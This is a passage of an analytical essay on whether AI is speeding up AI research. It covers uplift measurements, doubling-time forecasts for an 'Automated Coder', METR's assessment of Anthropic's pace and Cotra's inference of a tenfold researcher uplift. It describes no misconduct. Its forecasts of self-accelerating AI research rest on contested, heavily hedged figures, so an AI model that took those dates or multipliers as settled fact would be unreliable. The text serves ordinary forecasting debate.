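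The reply is more convincing about whether progress speeds up or slows down than about the probabilities that people quote. The survey of five researchers did not supply r, so a bad survey wouldn't change whether the simulated pace rises or falls, but it could change the one-year figures a lot. If the range for the initial speedup were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the probability of three years of progress in one year at a constant pace would fall from 60% to 35%. A company that reached full automation could replace this guess with a measurement, and a single speedup figure would then be very informative.

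### Before full automation

So far, companies have measured speedups while people still did part of the research, and under those conditions the elasticity isn't 1. In the earlier example, two companies both had a multiplier of 2, and the one whose people still did a quarter of the work had an elasticity of about 0.2. With r at 1.2, that company's progress is slowing, although the shortcut predicts that it will accelerate.

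Near-full automation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose AI does 99% of the research work 50 times as fast as people would, and people do the last 1% at their old speed. Uplift is about 34, but the human part takes up a third of the total time, so the elasticity is only 0.66. With r at 1.2, εr is 0.8, which is too low for self-acceleration. If AI then becomes 500 times as fast as people at the same tasks, uplift rises to about 83, but the elasticity falls to 0.17 because the human part now takes up most of the total time.

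The error can also go the other way. If one more doubling of software let AI take over the last 1% at the same speed, uplift would rise from 83 to 500, an average elasticity of about 2.6 over that doubling. An observer who assumed an elasticity of 1 would overestimate acceleration while the bottleneck lasted and underestimate it when the bottleneck disappeared. To use the shortcut safely, the observer would have to know that people no longer do any essential part of the research, which they can't tell from a speedup figure.

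Forethought simulated a gradual approach to full automation, in which AI help starts by adding 10% to the pace of software progress and grows over five years to the full speedup of between 2 and 32. The probability of ten years of progress in one is 32% in this version, up from 17%. Forethought attributes the increase to more favourable inputs, namely that software at the earlier starting date has further to go and its returns to research are higher, with a median r of 1.7. But the speedup grows over those five years on a schedule that Forethought chose, regardless of how much the simulated software improves. A company that measures a speedup of 2 therefore can't use the simulation to find out whether it is on its way to 8.

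Even under full automation, more AI labour might not produce proportionally more research. Forethought assumes that labour can keep substituting for experiments at a steady rate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if labour is a poor enough substitute for computing power, research output approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs, and the effective elasticity falls towards 0.

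Time also limits growth, because improved software has to become a working AI system before it adds to the workforce. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. In the simple growth model, any r above 1 leads to infinite software in finite time. Ord shows that this can't happen with a fixed generation time, however much each generation improves, because only a finite number of generations fit into a finite period. He expects the fastest phase of growth to end when companies can't shorten the loop any further.

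Forethought tested a related worry with a version of its model in which companies have to retrain their AI from scratch. Each time the pace of research doubles, companies use one extra doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of their training runs. The results barely changed, with the probability of three years of progress in one at 57% with retraining and 56% without it. So retraining does not by itself undermine the forecast as long as companies can keep shortening their training runs, but Ord's point applies when they no longer can.

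Other feedback loops could make r > 1 too strict a test. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that only software improves. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, when modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years. Software research with an r below 1 might therefore slow down if hardware stayed fixed, yet still be part of a wider acceleration.

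In the meantime, Eth and Davidson recommend repeated measurements rather than a single one. They want AI companies to keep measuring software progress and to disclose the results to trusted outsiders. They also suggest tracking how much AI raises staff productivity over time and extrapolating the trend to more powerful systems. They expect these measurements to show how close the field is to the later stage at which their shortcut applies.

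### A high speedup as a sign of position

A single speedup figure can still change a forecast today if the forecaster already has a view of how uplift rises on the way to full automation. In the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's staff poll, Greenblatt wrote that his forecasts would shorten if he came to believe that AI really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. His median forecast for AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole would move from five years away to 2.5.

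He meant a fourfold speedup of all the staff's work, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely and guessed 1.55 himself. Kwa (2026) puts the uplift from coding agents alone above 2, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

A fourfold gain would mean faster progress, but Greenblatt attributes almost all of his shift towards earlier automation to learning that AI is further along than he thought. He expects AI to reach an uplift of 4 only when it is close to automating coding, so if the uplift is already 4, AI must be most of the way there.

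A rough calculation with his own constants supports the distinction. An uplift of 1.55 makes overall AI progress about 1.18 times as fast as it would be without AI, and an uplift of 4 makes it 1.75 times as fast. Progress that would take four years at the lower pace would therefore take about 2.7 years at the higher one. The remaining cut, from 2.7 years to 1.3, has to come from a shorter distance. Speed probably contributes even less than this, since a four-year forecast presumably already allows for AI becoming more helpful along the way.

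Doctors reason similarly when they use a growth chart to estimate a child's age from height. A height of 1.4 metres suggests an age of about ten, and the chart shows how fast children of that age usually grow. The height alone doesn't show how fast the child is growing. If the chart describes the wrong population, both the age and the expected growth will be wrong.

Greenblatt's chart is his judgement about how useful AI will be at each level of capability, so a surprising measurement could mean that the chart is wrong. An uplift of 4 might show that AI is more capable than he thought, or that AI of the capability he expected is more useful for research than he thought. In the second case, the remaining gap in capability before full automation would be as large as before. He says he would revise both beliefs, but that the first revision would account for most of the change in his forecast.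 The uplift figure alone doesn't show how much to revise each belief, and an independent measure of the AI's capability would help.

Greenblatt does draw one conclusion about the future trend from a large speedup, which is that if weaker models already caused it, a stronger model should cause an even larger one. Anthropic had argued that even if AI had caused an acceleration in the run-up to Mythos Preview, earlier models would have been responsible, so the acceleration wouldn't show that Mythos itself was speeding up research. Greenblatt thinks this gets things backwards. Greenblatt's argument is a good reason to expect the elasticity to be above 0. But if a new model helps only slightly more than the last one, which is consistent with that argument, the elasticity could still be below break-even, and progress would then slow down.

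Forecasters who want to predict a date from a present speedup therefore also use a rate of change. The AI Futures Project's simple model for predicting when AI will automate coding has three inputs, including today's coding uplift and a present-day doubling time, which can't be worked out from the uplift alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, sets the uplift at 2, after weighing Anthropic's poll result of 4 against a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt for AI research labour as a whole. Greenblatt also tracks the change over time in *My picture of the present in AI*, estimating that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by April.

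## The view that the trend in the speedup has to be measured

A company that finds its programmers working twice as fast with AI may want to know when they will work twenty times as fast. That depends on how quickly the speedup is growing, so on this view the company has to measure the speedup more than once. The AI Futures Project based a forecast on this idea in August 2026.

### A forecast with three inputs

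In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. They measure progress towards it by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. Coding uplift is probably higher than researcher uplift because it leaves out the rest of research, where AI helps less.

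An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The model therefore tracks the uplift minus 1, called the excess below, and assumes that it grows exponentially. If uplift is 2 today, the excess is 1. After one doubling the uplift is 3, after two it is 5, and after three it is 9. The wait until uplift reaches a target is

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift's excess over 1, and a target uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

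With a doubling time of 2 months, the same company reaches that point in 8.5 months, in the spring of 2027. With a doubling time of 10 months, it takes 42 months, until early 2030. Someone who knows only that uplift is 2 can't choose between these dates.

The wait also depends on the present level of uplift. With the other inputs unchanged, it is 44 months if uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, 26 months if it is 1.5, and 13 months if it is 4. The target matters less, since raising it to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds three and a half months.

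The doubling time has to come from two dates at which AI was already helping. An earlier objection counted the time before AI was useful, when uplift must have been 1, as a second measurement. That point can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because the excess of uplift over 1 was then 0, and 0 stays 0 however often it doubles.

The full model is more flexible: the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the doubling time shortens as full automation approaches. But to get a date from this model using uplift data, the AI Futures Project still has to enter both the present uplift and the present doubling time.

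The group lacked such data until recently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and called the size of AI's effect on research unclear. The *q1 2026 timelines update* ranked a solid trend in coding uplift high among the evidence that could change the forecast.

### Where the doubling time comes from

The trend Kokotajlo used comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The median answer was an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The average was 4 with Mythos Preview, seven months later. The uplift above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months.

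The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project therefore dates the model to when one on the trend would have reached that score, which stretches the seven months to about twelve and a half. Two surveys aren't enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If it was a one-off jump, the correction is right. If it was the start of a faster trend, the correction removes some of the acceleration that the forecast is meant to capture.

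Kokotajlo's own median is longer still, at 5 months, partly because he defers to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

The surveys also covered different people, with the earlier one limited to the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one being the poll of 130 research staff. If heavy users gained more than their colleagues in 2025, the typical employee started from a lower uplift and the real rise was steeper than the two figures suggest. Greenblatt complained in his Redwood Research post that almost nothing about the later survey was public when its figure came out, although the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence of the speedup.

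Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project accepts this but argues that the trend is still usable unless the bias has grown a lot. Suppose staff always report twice the true excess. If the reported excess rose from 0.25 to 3, the true excess rose from 0.125 to 1.5. Both increases are twelvefold, so the doubling time is the same. Kokotajlo can therefore take a growth rate from the surveys while putting the present speedup at 2 instead of the surveys' 4.

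The argument works only if the bias multiplies the excess. If staff instead always report an uplift 0.2 too high, the true figure rose from 1.05 to 3.8. The excess then grew 56-fold and doubled every 1.2 months, faster than the reported excess did. If they report it 0.25 or more too high, there was no excess at the start, so it had no doubling time. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. If Anthropic's staff were off by a similar amount that September, AI wasn't yet helping them.

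A growing bias is a more serious problem, and there is reason to expect one, because as AI gets better, people use it for more jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long it would have taken without AI, the week's output is at least 3.9 times the normal amount (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website is of little use.

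Suppose an earlier model had made the same website only three times as fast, which gives 1.2 by the same calculation. Better AI help with one unimportant job would then have raised the reported speedup from 1.2 to 3.9, close to the rise in Anthropic's surveys, while the value of the work hardly changed. In a later poll, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless, but it concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

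### Several dates from one survey

METR got a trend from a single survey by asking people about the past. In the survey mentioned earlier, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about March 2025, March 2026 and March 2027 in the same wording. Their median answers were 1.3, 2 and 2.5. By these answers, the excess over 1 rose from 0.3 to 1 between the first two dates, doubling about every 7 months. Respondents expected it to reach 1.5 by March 2027, a doubling time of about 20 months.

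METR asked about the value of people's work because of cases like the website. Value here means what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer for the present was 3.

Asking about every date at once keeps the people and the wording the same, which Anthropic's two surveys did not do, but it makes the figure for 2025 depend on memory. METR notes that the remembered 1.3 agrees with what developers in its early-2025 experiment believed at the time. But that experiment found that AI had slowed them down by about 20%, so the 2026 respondents may have accurately remembered a mistaken impression.

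An error in the remembered figure greatly changes the trend. If the true value for March 2025 was 1.1 and the value for 2026 is right, the excess over 1 grew tenfold over the year, doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7. If the true value was 1 or less, there is again no doubling time.

People who give all three answers in one sitting may also report a smoother trend than they experienced. METR's checks for careless answers also slightly favor a smooth trend, because they count a fall between 2025 and 2026 as a possible sign of poor data. The effect of these checks is probably small, since METR removed only 10 of 359 responses and most of its main results don't depend on where it set the cut-off.

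Respondents had used coding agents for only seven months on average, so part of the rise since March 2025 probably comes from people starting to use agents, which they can do only once. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that something else, such as better models, will replace that source of growth.

The table shows when a company with an uplift of 2 would reach a target of 20 at each doubling time. METR's respondents estimated the value of all their work, not the speed of their coding, so their rows only show how much the date depends on the trend.

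| Basis for the trend | Doubling time of the excess | Months from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff surveys, actual dates | 2 months | 8.5 |
| Anthropic staff surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 |
| METR survey, remembered rise from 2025 to 2026 | 7 months | 29 |
| METR survey, expected rise from 2026 to 2027 | 20 months | 87 |

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by applying the same measure to old and new records. Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, in the second quarter of 2025, contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of such an engineer's work on 2% of the days they worked. A year later, the share was 8%.

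Uplift clearly rose, but the fourfold rise in the number of exceptional days doesn't mean that uplift rose fourfold, because a modest improvement across all days can push many more of them over a fixed threshold. Epoch AI also treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### From code output to researcher uplift

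Anthropic's records of its own code give a series of measurements that doesn't depend on memory or opinion, but it is difficult to convert an amount of code into an amount of research. Kwa did this for the second quarter of 2026, when code per person was 8 times its old level.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that research output is the product of the square roots of the amount of code and the amount of everything else. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, which is the uplift of about 2.8 mentioned earlier. The 1.77-fold pace of software progress follows from that uplift.

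Using the square root assumes that code can substitute for other work to a particular degree, and nobody knows the right degree. More code could be almost useless without more thinking, and vice versa, or each could easily replace the other. Kwa tried a range of values for the degree of substitution and found that the result barely changed.

The uplift is a little under 3 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for thinking, because researchers move their time to where it does the most good. If code is a poor substitute, they will spend less time coding and more time thinking as they code faster. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made them extremely fast at coding, which frees up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a modest gain in speed is enough to explain the extra code.

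The table shows three of Kwa's cases. The last column shows what his formulas give for a 45-fold rise in code, the figure for the following quarter.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour if code is up 8 times | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift if code is up 8 times | Researcher uplift if code is up 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
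| 1 (square-root rule) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The estimates agree closely at 8 partly by luck. Kwa shows that the effect of substitutability almost cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. At 45 the effect no longer cancels out, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of three.

Kwa worries more about whether a line of code is still as valuable as it was. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, he estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 experiment added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

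Some of the new code also does little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's dependencies and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People may do such work because it has become easy or fun. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which human review absorbed the gains from coding agents, so more code did not lead to more finished software.

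Kwa's calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises to 3.2. His overall estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gives the caveats more weight and thinks the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times than 8, which would mean an uplift of 1.6 by the square-root rule. Rush also objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric.

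### Four quarters of code output

Kwa also gives the code figures for the two quarters before, and Anthropic has since disclosed one for the quarter after. The table below applies his square-root rule to all four figures. It only illustrates how a trend can change as data come in, because Kwa did not intend the rule for this purpose and the last figure may not be comparable with the others.

| Quarter | Code per engineer, relative to the old level | Uplift by the square-root rule | Uplift minus 1 | Doubling time since the previous quarter |
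|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 months |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 8 months |
| Q3 2026 | over 45 | over 6.7 | over 5.7 | under 1.8 months |

In the summer of 2026, a forecaster with the first three rows would have concluded that uplift was still growing, but much more slowly than before. Another quarter of growth at the same rate would have brought code output to 11 times the old level. The reported figure was over 45 times, which made that quarter's growth the fastest in the series.

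AI's tendency to write longer code does not explain the pattern. Kwa notes that AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so a switch from human code to longer AI code can't account for most of the later increases. Dividing every quarter by 1.83 gives an excess of 0.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 4.0, and its growth slows down and speeds up at the same points as in the undivided figures.

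The 45-fold figure comes from an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its stock-market listing. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, the filing compares the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter with the daily average for 2024. Some coverage went further, such as TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), whose headline presents the increase in code as an increase in "productivity".

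The earlier figures use different baselines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 in another, while Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Whether the baseline is 2024 alone or 2021 to 2024 makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat over those years. Output had started to climb by 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline, and eight times that baseline would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

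A change in what Anthropic counts could matter more. The eightfold figure covers code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's separate estimate of the share of its code that Claude writes is higher when scripts and experimental code are included. If the filing also counts such code, part of the jump from 8 to 45 comes from the broader definition. The number of people in the calculation could also have changed, because Anthropic's earlier chart averaged over everyone who had contributed code in the past twelve months, including non-engineers.

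The last row is doubtful for another reason. Under the square-root rule, people code 45 times as fast per hour, far above the uplift of 20 at which Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder. Either his target is too low or many of the new lines of code are worth much less than the old ones.

Because the lucky cancellation no longer holds, the result also depends on how well code substitutes for other work. In the third quarter, the excess was doubling about every 5 months if code is a poor substitute, or in little more than a month if it is a good one. Growth picks up after the second quarter in both cases, but the two rates would imply very different dates for an Automated Coder.

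### How the November update used a second date

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after one new estimate, which seems to count against the view that a trend is needed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and calculated that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7. That factor applies to the overall pace of AI progress, so it is a much bigger effect than an uplift of 1.7 among programmers. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

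All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and the others expected it later.

A single figure could change the forecast because the group already had a model that simulates thousands of possible histories. The forecasters kept only the histories in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7 or more in November 2026. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The growth rate came from the model's assumptions about how AI's help increases over time.

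They then added a second estimate, a factor of 1.2 for May 2026, which moved the forecast later. In most of the simulated histories that reached 1.7 by November, the factor was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. AI still looked further along in November than expected, but the May estimate showed that it had been moving more slowly than the model assumed.

The same thing happens in one of the group's simpler forecasts, which is based on how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to AI's effect on research. If staff reports about the past year are accurate, this method gives December 2027. If AI was not speeding up research twelve months ago, it gives July 2027. Both versions use the same present speedup, so the five-month difference comes entirely from the forecasters' assumptions about the past.

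If the uplift that staff report for themselves grows at a constant exponential rate, the projected date is later, in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think that a constant rate may be too cautious, but that the reported uplift may be too high.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's faster progress. He also objects to using the METR estimate to predict AI that beats human experts at nearly everything, because the estimate covers only the automation of AI research. Measuring the trend in research speed well wouldn't answer this second objection, since progress outside AI research could depend on data that a faster laboratory can't produce.

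### How many measurements each claim needs

Two measurements of the speedup give its average rate of growth between two dates. At least three are needed to tell whether that rate is rising or falling, because the rates over two periods have to be compared.

| Claim about a company | Minimum number of speedup measurements | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes its research faster today | 1 | A credible estimate of the pace without AI |
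| The speedup is growing | 2 | The same definition and comparable staff at both dates |
| The speedup will reach a target by a certain date | 2 | A target and an assumed shape for future growth |
| Rising speedups are making progress accelerate now | 2, close together | How fast the pace without AI is changing |
| The speedup is growing faster than it used to | 3 | Errors smaller than the change in growth |

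The slope can partly replace the uplift elasticity, which the earlier derivation used only to calculate the growth of uplift. An observer who has measured uplift at two recent dates can enter its growth directly, without knowing how much the software improved in between.

Suppose the example company in that derivation has just reached a researcher uplift of 2, which makes its research about 1.5 times as fast as before. The excess then has to be doubling about every 9 months to hold the pace steady.

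Progress at this company would be accelerating with Kokotajlo's 5 months, if that figure applied to researcher uplift, and with the 7 months from METR's respondents. With the 20 months the respondents expect for the following year, progress would be slowing down even though the speedup was still going up. The threshold of 9 months depends on the returns to research and on how fast the company adds people and chips.

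Measurement error makes a change in slope especially hard to detect. Suppose the true uplift is 1.5, then 2, then 3, at six-month intervals. The excess over 1 doubles each time, from 0.5 to 1 to 2, so its growth rate is constant. If the company measures the middle value as 2.2, the excess appears to grow 2.4-fold and then only 1.7-fold, so growth seems to be slowing. A measurement of 1.8 would make growth seem to speed up, from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold.

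A 10% error in one of three surveys is thus enough to make a steady trend look like a slowdown or a takeoff. Staff surveys and code counts are probably less accurate than that. More frequent surveys would help only if their errors differed from one survey to the next, because a bias that grows steadily with AI's abilities would still look like a real trend. METR wants to survey the same people again, so that it can compare the value of 2.5 they predicted for March 2027 with what they report then.

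## The view that a year of faster progress already implies a rising speedup

If a company keeps up a doubled pace of progress for a year, that is almost as informative as a second measurement. The company uses up easy ideas twice as fast as it used to, so each further improvement takes more work. If its staff and computing power grow no faster than before, AI must be helping more at the end of the year than at the start, even though the pace hasn't changed.

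Cotra applied this reasoning to Anthropic on November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of the company. She concluded that AI may already make Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team did not ask to try those models.

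The public part of the case relies on scores from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast these scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025, which gives a pace ratio.

| Estimate | Pace ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
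| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

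METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The overall judgement of "about 2" also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after. Including the newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation hard to defend. Even Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

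METR also tentatively estimated that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7, the factor the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

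Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed to the faster progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question. The pace ratio is easier to check, because METR published a graph of the scores and other people have since fitted their own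 lines to it.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, infers the researchers' speedup from the doubled pace of progress.

AI help speeds up only the software part of progress, so if capabilities advance twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software progress must be more than twice as fast. Cotra puts it at 2.5 to 3 times the old pace. The figure is 2.5 if software used to supply two thirds of all progress, and 3 if it supplied half. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

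Cotra converts software progress to labour by assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of labour. AI would then have to make researchers 4 times as productive to double software progress and 9 times as productive to triple it. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, those multiples would be 3.5 and 7.4.

Those figures apply on the first day of the faster pace. After that, the help from AI has to keep growing to make up for the harder problems, because hiring still grows at roughly its old rate. Cotra thinks the uplift needed may be about 10 after several months, although she calls the figure very uncertain.

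Like Greenblatt, she means a speedup across all of a researcher's work. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that speedup by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

The first step assumes that a point on the AECI scale corresponds to the same amount of effective compute at every level. That may not hold for the newest models, which score near the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks. If a point now corresponds to less effective compute than before, software progress has sped up less than she calculates, and the uplift is also smaller.

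### What the growth equation adds

The growth equation introduced earlier supports the inference and gives it a size. Suppose software progress runs at k times its old pace, g₀, and stays there. The growth of the pace is then zero, so the rise in uplift must exactly make up for the extra difficulty that staff and computing power don't cover:

growth of u = (k − 1) × g₀ / r

The right side is positive whenever k is above 1, so uplift has to keep rising for as long as the faster pace lasts, whatever the returns to research.

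The example company's software efficiency used to triple every year, and its r is 1.2. To keep software progress at double that pace for a year, uplift must rise 2.5-fold (3^(1/1.2)), from 3.2 to 7.9. As in the earlier example, the speedup multiplier rises from 2 to about 3.5 while the pace ratio stays at 2. This happens because the company has used up so many ideas that, without AI, its software progress would now run at 0.58 times the old pace.

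AI's share of the acceleration therefore depends on the baseline. AI has raised progress from 1 to 2 relative to last year's pace, but from 0.58 to 2 relative to what the company could do today without it. The company now needs all of AI's present help to keep a pace that a multiplier of 2 was enough to reach a year earlier.

The next table applies the formula to the range of pace ratios that METR considers possible. It uses Cotra's square-root rule, Greenblatt's estimate that software supplies two thirds of progress, and the same r and baseline as in the example. It assumes that AI causes the whole increase.

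| Overall pace relative to the old one | Software pace | Uplift needed at the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 63 | about 250 |

The estimate of 10 is close to what the table gives for a year at 1.7 times the old pace, the factor left for AI under METR's attribution. It also matches about four months at double the old pace, which fits Cotra's "several months". But a modest uncertainty about the pace produces a very large uncertainty about the uplift, which ranges from about 3 to about 250 in the last column. Nobody believes that Anthropic's researchers work 250 times as fast as they would without AI, so if the constants are roughly right, AI can't have tripled the overall pace for a whole year.

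The implied rise in uplift depends as much on the returns to research, r, as on the pace of progress. If software progress doubles its old rate, uplift has to grow almost 16-fold in a year when r is 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, but only 1.4-fold when r is 3.6, the top. It is therefore much safer to conclude that uplift rose than to say by how much.

The inference holds even if the pace varied during the year, because the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the total progress the company made, regardless of when it made it. Suppose the example company averaged double its old software pace. If it ended the year at exactly double, it needs an uplift of 7.9 today. If it sped up throughout the year and ended at triple the old pace, it needs an uplift of about 16. Even if it has dropped back to its old pace, it needs an uplift of 2.5 to stay there.

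### Comparing the result with staff reports

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, and Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with that figure. If two independent methods gave nearly the same answer, both would be more credible.

The staff figure is weak evidence, though. It comes from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to rate how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average for October was about 12. Brinsa reports that METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

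The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because many different assumptions give a figure near 12. If software progress has run at twice its old pace for a year, the square-root rule gives an uplift of 12 when r is 1. At 2.5 times the old pace, the same uplift requires an r of 2.5. Both values of r are well within Forethought's range. A poll result of 6 or 20 would have been almost as easy to fit.

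The polls may be more useful as a trend. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 4 in the March poll and three times that about seven months later, in October, which is growth of 6.6-fold a year. With r at 1.2, uplift would have to grow 2.5-fold to 6.2-fold a year to keep software progress at 2 to 3 times its old pace. On these figures, uplift has been growing slightly faster than needed to hold that pace, so progress would be accelerating. The comparison fails if staff exaggerated more in October than in March, or if an emoji poll attracts more enthusiastic answers than the March survey of 130 people did.

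### When a year of faster progress doesn't imply rising uplift

A year of faster progress can replace a second measurement of the speedup only if the pace stayed high, non-AI inputs grew at their old rate, and improvements kept getting harder to find. Readers of METR's assessment dispute the first and third conditions, and an Anthropic researcher gave a reason to doubt the second.

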